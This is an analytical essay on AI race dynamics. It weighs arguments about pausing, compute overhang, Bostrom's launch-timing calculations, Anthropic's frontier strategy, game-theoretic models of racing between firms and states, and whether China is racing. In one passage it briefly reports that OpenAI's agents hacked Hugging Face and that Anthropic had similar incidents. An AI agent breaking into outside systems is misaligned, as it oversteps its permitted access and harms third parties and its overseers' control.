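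The argument also depends on the assumption that AGI ends the other dangers. If AGI left the state risk unchanged, both worlds would face 20 years of it by year 20. The fast world's total risk would then be about 34.6%, against 30.5% for the slow world whose AGI was only slightly safer. People who favor speed on these grounds therefore have to explain how AGI would prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and how soon.

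### Pauses and overhangs

A pause might also increase risk later by creating an overhang, which is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, the first developer to resume will have far more computing power than it had before.

OpenAI used this reasoning early on to argue for starting sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), it said that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and for more powerful systems to follow slowly. Starting sooner would leave less of an overhang, so capability would grow more gradually and people would have time to learn from each system. If AGI came late, when huge data centers already existed, developers could immediately run it at enormous scale.

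A pause in AI development could make later progress faster if the supply of computing power keeps growing. Suppose the supply doubles every six months and developers pause for a year. They would return with four times as much computing power. If that let them work twice as fast, a year's research would take six months. AGI would arrive only six months later than without the pause, and everyone would have half as long to adjust to each advance. More computing power can also offset a partial slowdown. In one scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving the share of computing power that goes to research lengthens an 18-month period of rapid progress to only 22.1 months.

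A pause also leaves existing AI systems in use. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which systems that have advanced faster than safety research remain dangerous while developers pause, until that research catches up.

But in these examples the overhang shortens the delay without eliminating it, and safety researchers can use the remaining time. The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. A limit on chip production would prevent much of it. Even without such a limit, companies might order fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short pause that covers only training and that everyone expects to end soon.

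The argument for starting early also gives little support to a developer that is buying chips as fast as it can. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. OpenAI's 2023 reasoning implies that plentiful computing power makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. Starting early keeps progress gradual only if computing power stays scarce, but an AI boom gives investors a reason to build more of it.

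### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the United States must stay well ahead of China so that it has room to get safety right when AI becomes most dangerous. He has since founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes that he also stresses the threat of authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first. It links this to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "world in chains", a catastrophe in which a worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent because surveillance and indoctrination make resistance impossible.

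The safety argument for speed is that a country 12 months ahead could stop developing more powerful systems for nine months and still be in front, while a country one month ahead couldn't. Hurrying now might therefore make it possible to be careful later, when researchers have the dangerous systems to work with.

The argument requires a leader who would stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that even a company that cares only about profit may have a reason to do so. In their model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

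If the risk is high enough, the leader's best plan is to go a certain distance beyond what safety research can support, then pause until either the research or the rival catches up. The leader already earns more than its rival, so it has a lot to lose in a disaster. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) similarly suggests that a team far enough ahead may be able to take as much care as society would want and still win.

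These results give the argument some support, but only if the leader believes the danger is high and knows how large its lead is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while. A leader that thinks it is a year ahead may be only four months ahead, and if it suspects this, it won't use its whole apparent lead to slow down.

A more basic difficulty is that the high stakes used to justify building a lead also make it harder to give any of it up for safety. In the model, a firm that loses first place earns less but can start developing again at any time. Aschenbrenner, however, assumes that second place could mean living under another country's permanent control. If so, every month the leader spends on safety increases the chance of a disastrous defeat, which is a strong reason not to spend it.

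Current leads may also be too short. The American lead of several months over China might allow a pause of a few months if the American companies acted together. A single company would have less time, because its American competitors are close enough behind that they could overtake it sooner. Racing may not lengthen these leads, since rivals are likely to speed up in response.

A few months could still matter if safety research went unusually fast once AGI existed, as Bostrom expects. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can study the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, before the easier problems run out. If he is right, three months at that stage might be worth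 more than a year now. His guess is reasonable, but he assumes these rates in his model and doesn't measure them.

### The lives lost while waiting

Bostrom also argues that delay does harm even if no catastrophe happens in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, many from aging and disease, and he thinks superintelligence could cure or prevent most of these conditions. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but who will probably die without it.

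His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase a person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years equals 42 years on average.

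That figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, but few people who want to slow down are limited to those two options. It also depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The acceptable risk is much lower when waiting makes AI safer. Suppose launching AGI today carried a 20% risk, and safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months in this case. If the risk today were 50%, the best delay would be 9.4 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 19%. If safety work halved the risk each year, the best delay would be 2.6 years even from a starting risk of 20%, and the risk at launch would be just over 3%. Delays are shorter when safety work is very fast, because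 the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting does little to reduce it.

The eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. Bostrom also says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medical progress without AGI would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most of them would then live to see the launch.

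All these calculations count only the interests of people alive today. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and delaying superintelligence by a few decades is a much smaller one. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. According to a foreword to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he set aside an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk to keep the paper from growing longer. In a reply to a reader of the paper, he says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

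This choice has a large effect on the answer. The table assumes that the risk is 20% today, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that a safe AGI would end the danger of waiting. The rows differ only in the size of that danger. The first row uses the death rate that follows from Bostrom's 40 years, and the others count only catastrophes. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

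| What counts as a loss while waiting | Yearly danger | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death | 2.5% | 8 months | about 19% |
| Catastrophe, with a high state risk | 1% | about 8 years | about 9% |
| Catastrophe, with a lower state risk | 0.2% | about 22 years | about 2% |

Someone trying to save people alive now could therefore accept a launch risk that would be reckless for someone trying to preserve humanity's future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish decision-makers should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. It adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because such people might respond by launching sooner. Bostrom points out that even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

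Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His advice helps only if someone can stop once AGI exists. In a close race, if a developer paused for a year to make its system safe, a less careful rival might launch first.

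## The view that a careful developer should stay at the frontier

A developer that thinks its rivals are careless can stay out of the race, or it can compete and try to make the race safer. Anthropic chose to compete, arguing that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, the world is safer with safety-minded developers among the leaders. In a forum comment, kouteiheika quoted a passage attributed to the company that describes this as "a calculated bet".

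Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why a company worried about AI would build it. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since extended the argument in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a middle way between refusing to build AI, which he says would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it too fast, which he says would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

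Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Unlike the strategy of winning a long lead and using it to work on safety, this approach could work even if Anthropic never finished first.

Anthropic expects that being at the frontier will let it study the most advanced models, influence its rivals and the law, and ensure that a careful developer does part of the frontier work. But one more strong competitor may make every developer hurry.

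### The world with and without a developer

Amodei says Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Comparing Anthropic's safety practices with OpenAI's can't test this claim, because a company could be more careful than all its rivals and still make the world more dangerous if its arrival made them less careful.

The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. Before they left OpenAI, several of them had shown that AI improves predictably with scale and had led the training of GPT-3. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster, but it might also have been more careful, and it would have had one fewer competitor.

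Someone could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want it to stay in business. If it closed now, its rivals could hire its staff and would keep everything they had learned from it.

Nobody can observe what the world would be like without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. The most useful cases are those where a rival changed its plans soon after Anthropic acted, and where one can guess what the rival would otherwise have done.

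### Research on the most advanced models

*Core views* gives several reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, the company expects that only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

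These are good reasons to work with advanced models, but weaker reasons to build them. Outside researchers can study open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. But they can't study unreleased models, and few could afford to test a new safety method while training a model as large as those. The advantage of working inside a frontier developer amounts to months of earlier access and a great deal of computing power.

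Amodei's view of earlier models complicates the argument. He says slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were so simple. He thinks today's models are far more informative. If he is right, any competition added by joining the frontier early began immediately, before much of the research benefit arrived.

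The research also has to reach other developers. Matuschak's critical notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, ask whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. Anthropic publishes much of that work and says it generally keeps capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress. But the two overlap, since training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views* acknowledges that people dispute whether this counts as safety research, but argues that it does, partly because later safety methods build on it.

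### Influence on rivals

Amodei's main example of the race to the top comes from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

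The story is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and outsiders can't check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay in his newsletter thezvi in December 2026, likes the tactic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices. That would mislead the other companies about what attracts recruits.

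It is easier to document the spread of safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic says it had hoped its policy would encourage others to do so.

But governments also wanted such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic may have led its rivals to act sooner, or shaped what they wrote, without being the reason they acted. A published policy also makes a company safer only if the company follows it.

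If rivals follow a company when it tightens its rules, they may also follow when it loosens them. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The best evidence of direct influence comes from September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have nearly the same access as employees and would check whether the company followed its safety practices. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman said in response that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Since he was answering Amodei's proposal, coincidence is unlikely. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

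Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. He welcomes this but thinks the companies have given less access than they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Influence on the law, and the charge of self-interest

A leading developer can also try to influence legislation. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reports that in June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. He wanted a national standard requiring companies to be open about risks. The plan failed, but it's hard to say how much he contributed. Some Republicans also opposed it, and it was at risk under the Senate's budget rules because it had little to do with federal spending.

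Safety frameworks are a clearer example. GovAI says they have served as a foundation for AI regulation around the world. Lawmakers may find it easier to require what companies already do, and only a company that builds frontier models can show that a rule for such models is workable by following it.

Critics reply that the leaders want rules that protect their position. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush new companies that couldn't afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks such rules let established companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

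In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail unless the law backs them. They would either earn far less than the people they were checking and hope for jobs at the company, or earn similar salaries from funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

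Amodei answers some of this in his second essay. He calls for laws that would make testing and evaluators compulsory, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by Mowshowitz). He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. These positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits, so they are hard to explain as attempts to protect it.

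A rule can help Anthropic and still lower the risk. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, although Lifland thinks Amodei's plans don't go nearly far enough. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has no AI models to sell, so his support suggests that the proposals have merit apart from their benefit to Anthropic. The worry about newcomers is separate and depends on whom the rules cover. If they applied only to frontier developers, a small company could ignore them until it tried to join the leaders, but joining would then cost more.

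### What a careful share of the frontier is worth

The benefit of having a careful developer among the leaders depends on whether the danger comes only from the first AGI or from every AGI.

Suppose two ordinary developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with their AGI. A careful third developer, with a 10% chance, then joins them. The numbers are invented.

| Who could cause a catastrophe | Risk without the careful developer | Risk with it |
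|---|---|---|
| Only the first to build AGI | 20% | 16.7% |
| Any developer that builds AGI | 36% | 42.4% |

In the first row, each developer is equally likely to finish first, so a careful newcomer lowers the others' chances of doing so. The benefit disappears if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points. In the second row, all the developers build AGI and their dangers are independent, so the newcomer adds another source of risk. It makes the world safer only if it cuts each rival's risk from 20% to below about 15.7%, or if its AI can protect people from the others' AI.

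Amodei says that well-directed AI from careful developers will probably be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He may be right, but he is assuming that defenders can keep up with attackers.

The second row probably better describes the present situation, because the leading developers are so close together. Unless the first one to build AGI could stop the rest, several would soon have it, and Anthropic's influence over its rivals would then matter more than its own share of the frontier.

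The example also assumes that the careful developer stays careful. Matuschak complains that *Core views* doesn't discuss incentives, even though founders, funders and employees would have strong reasons to go faster. The pressure has grown since then, because Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe.

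Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In one example reported by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blog is more skeptical about Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model, because no outsider saw the original schedule.

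### How much speed a careful competitor adds

The strongest evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival concerns a product it had chosen not to release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. OpenAI was considering launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, however, rumors of Anthropic's project led Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible, according to unnamed people cited by Inside Retail. One of them recalled having two weeks to ship it. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

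If this account is right, a rumor about Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by about three months. Keeping Claude off the market didn't prevent the pressure, because OpenAI only had to believe a competitor was close. OpenAI had already been planning a chat product, though, and GPT-4 still came out in March 2023, so the episode is better evidence that competition speeds up products than that it speeds up the most advanced models. But ChatGPT's success drew attention and money into AI, and that boom may have started a few months early too.

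According to the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), the founders of several AI labs claimed that they alone had the morals and skill to keep AI from endangering humanity. Their disputes led some of them to leave and start new labs, and each split added competition that pushed the companies to go faster. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the argument for participation, so it can justify one new competitor after another. But the history doesn't show how much each split mattered, because better chips and the promise of profit would have attracted other companies anyway.

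A company that stays slightly behind should put less pressure on its rivals. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and wouldn't push the frontier. According to the post, Anthropic abandoned this approach with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 without clearly admitting it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index.

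Even that record doesn't show how much less advanced the frontier would have been without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google might have moved more slowly with less competition, or they might have hired Anthropic's researchers and moved faster. After the September essay, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If so, without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down without losing it. Google's strong models that autumn make such a lead less likely.

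Using a model, Lifland's group estimates that if one company starts a large training run six weeks late while other research continues, dangerous capabilities are delayed by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. It also applies only to a brief delay, so it can't show what would happen if Anthropic left the field.

If one company's choices have little effect on the pace of AI development, critics can't blame Anthropic for much of that pace, and Anthropic can't claim that slowing down alone would give the world much more time. The case for taking part would then depend almost entirely on Anthropic's influence over other companies and governments.

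### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a mistake because even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so persuading rivals to copy them speeds up development without making anyone safe.

Amodei accepts part of this. He says the race to the top works to some extent for any company but better for the leader, which can do more to raise others' standards. He also says that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic could set its example from second place. To answer him, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence it gains by being first outweighs the extra acceleration it causes. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the overall strategy,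 but he doesn't separate those two effects. His best example, recruiting, would probably work nearly as well for a company in close second place.

They also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. *Core views* considers three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate scenario, safety is possible but takes a great deal of research, and Anthropic thinks this is where it can help most. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control AI far more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

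Amodei now says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for this. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, American companies couldn't make AI safe enough on their own, even if they all copied Anthropic.

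Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which goes further than pacing development. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. *Core views* warns that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so it says Anthropic should assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has enough evidence to the contrary. But it doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, and a company with shareholders has reason to set that standard low.

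Stopping might also achieve little by itself. An earlier review by thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticized Amodei for affirming his commitment to racing, which he justified by saying that others will go ahead regardless. If he is right about that, they would also go ahead after Anthropic stopped. *Core views* says that in a pessimistic scenario the company's job would be to gather evidence of the danger and persuade the world's institutions to prevent it. Anthropic would have one advantage over outside critics, because it would be giving up a very large business to make its point.

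## The view that developers and states are not forced to race

People who hold this view accept that some companies, and perhaps some countries, are racing, but they deny that anything forces them to. Each may be racing because it expects the others to build AGI regardless. If so, a developer or state that slowed down might find its rivals willing to slow down too.

Katja Grace writes in a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, that people can be racing even if racing isn't in their interest. She imagines someone who says they must risk your family's lives to win a chess championship with enormous stakes. Before accepting that, you would want to know whether they were really in a championship.

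### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference. But two sides that are racing may be playing a different game. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In chicken, each side wants to race while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way.

The table gives A's payoffs in each game, and B's are the mirror image. The numbers are invented, and only their order within each column distinguishes the games.

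| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only A races** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Only B races** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both race** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assurance game has two equilibria, one in which neither side races and one in which both do. Both sides prefer the first, but a side that expects the other to race should race as well, since racing then earns it 1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

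Chicken also has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, but in each, one side races and the other gives way. Both want to be the one that races, so both have a reason to look reckless or to commit themselves publicly before the other does. If both commit to racing at the same time, each gets a payoff of 0.

The right policy depends on which game the developers or states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races. In an assurance game, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to prevent a race. In chicken, the same evidence encourages racing, because each side does best by racing when it is sure the other will give way.

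### When racing pays

Suppose that, for each side, winning a race to AGI is worth 100, sharing its benefits is worth 50, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If both sides hold back, they share the benefits. Any race, even by one side, has a chance q of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise, a side that races alone wins, and two racing sides are equally likely to win. These numbers are only illustrative.

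| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 0, 100(1 − q) |
| **A races** | 100(1 − q), 0 | 50(1 − q), 50(1 − q) |

If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back too and 100(1 − q) by racing, so A does better by racing only if q is below 50%. When q is 30%, racing gets A 70 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but when q is 60%, racing gets A only 40 and the game is an assurance game.

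This version treats catastrophe as no worse than losing, which few people would accept if catastrophe means that everyone dies. If catastrophe is worth −100 instead, racing against a restrained rival gives A 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. That is less than 50 once q passes 25%. The worse people consider catastrophe, the lower the probability of it at which they prefer mutual restraint.

A can still do better by racing if B is already racing. With catastrophe valued at −100 and q at 30%, A gets −30 by holding back while B races, and 5 by racing too. This is because B has already created the danger, and racing gives A a chance of winning.

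A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. When q is 30%, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 78% likely to do so. When q is 50%, a 33% chance is enough. When q is just above the 25% threshold, A would need to be almost certain that B will hold back, so a danger barely high enough to create an assurance game does little to make restraint likely.

The same example becomes a game of chicken if a second racer makes the race much more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% when one side races and 50% when both do. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 60, more than the 50 from sharing. But if the rival races, racing back is worth −25 and giving way is worth −20.

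### Two models of a race between countries

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both get D, a large negative number. Building against a rival who holds back pays only while the chance of losing control is below

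q* = W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the harm. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their own estimates, then, they may be in an assurance game.

The essay contrasts this with building nuclear weapons. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a country that has one when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. Building alone gains 1, staying out while the rival builds loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because the bomb threatens only the rival, whereas a superintelligent system might harm its builder.

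The value of W is open to dispute, though. One reader replied that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author answered that most government decision-makers don't think about life extension in this context, but company chiefs might. A leader who considered it would accept a higher risk, for the same reason that Bostrom's calculations favor an early launch.

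Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result despite their title. They work at RAND, the American research organization where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first. It gets A and the other gets B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, less than half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. When the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating pays if

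(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The left side is then 24, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 24 and an assurance game if c is above 24. If accelerating raises the chance only to 60%, the left side is 8, and mutual restraint is stable if c is above 8. A country therefore has much less reason to accelerate if it doubts that doing so would improve its chance of winning by much, even if winning is very valuable.

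In Abraham and colleagues' model, as in the worked example, a country whose rival accelerates always gains by accelerating too. They note that this could change if two hasty projects were more dangerous than one, a possibility the model leaves out. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and that governments decide how fast their companies go. The second assumption doesn't fit the United States well, because companies there set most of the pace.

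The two models differ most in how they define restraint. In the essay, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so it avoids the whole risk. In RAND's model, AGI arrives anyway, and restraint avoids only the danger that haste adds. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if countries hurry and 25% if they don't. Under the essay's model, the full 30% would be a reason to hold back, while under RAND's only the difference of five percentage points would be. Two governments could therefore be in an assurance game over whether to build superintelligence and in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to build it. If so, they would be less tempted to break a ban than to break an agreement to go slightly slower, although a ban would also mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence.

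Other work also rejects the idea that a prisoner's dilemma is inevitable. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a later RAND model, finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

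### How talk of a race can start one

In an assurance game, public statements can determine whether countries race. Take the example in which a country will hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was 85% likely to hold back, they would hold back. If American speeches about dominance lowered that figure to 70%, racing would become China's best choice, even though the technology and the payoffs had not changed. American officials would then see China racing and conclude that they had been right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both countries would race anyway.

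In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were early to distinguish the danger of race rhetoric from the danger of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would grow, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced ambitious goals.

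Ó hÉigeartaigh has since studied who promotes the story of a Chinese race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article based largely on a paper he co-wrote, warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and gives several examples of its use. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in government money to compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its requests for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules.

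Officials also use the arms-race argument. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that this is a central argument against regulating AI in the United States.

A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who make this one are sincere. There is also little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed what China does. The best evidence is a remark that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, heard at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant said the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. American limits on chip exports may have influenced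 Chinese leaders more than rhetoric has.

### Two races against rivals who had stopped

Haydn Belfield's forum post *Are you really in a race?* describes two occasions when Americans raced against an opponent who had decided not to compete.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States later started the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Germany decided against a comparable project, but the Americans didn't know this and kept going. By late 1944 it was clear to scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, that the Germans had given up. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, had joined because he feared a German bomb, so he left. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but none resigned.

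The other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range nuclear missiles. An official study, the Gaither Report, called for a large American build-up. In 1958 the Soviet Union decided against a build-up of its own, but the American effort lasted until 1962. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, believed in the gap. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

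Belfield concludes that both efforts mainly sped up dangerous developments that the other side wasn't pursuing. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had just discovered nuclear fission and Germany soon had a research program. The mistake was to continue after the reason for that fear had gone. The missile gap, by contrast, was a bad estimate from the beginning. In both cases, the people doing the work didn't learn the truth for more than two years, which would be a long time in AI.

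Belfield's two cases were chosen as warnings, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. Americans who expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb were right, and it tested one in 1949. The cases are still a good reason to check whether a rival is racing, and to keep checking after the work has begun.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The public evidence suggests that China's government is not running a national race to AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project would need.

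Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. A Chinese expert says in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that the idea isn't driving Communist Party policy or private investment.

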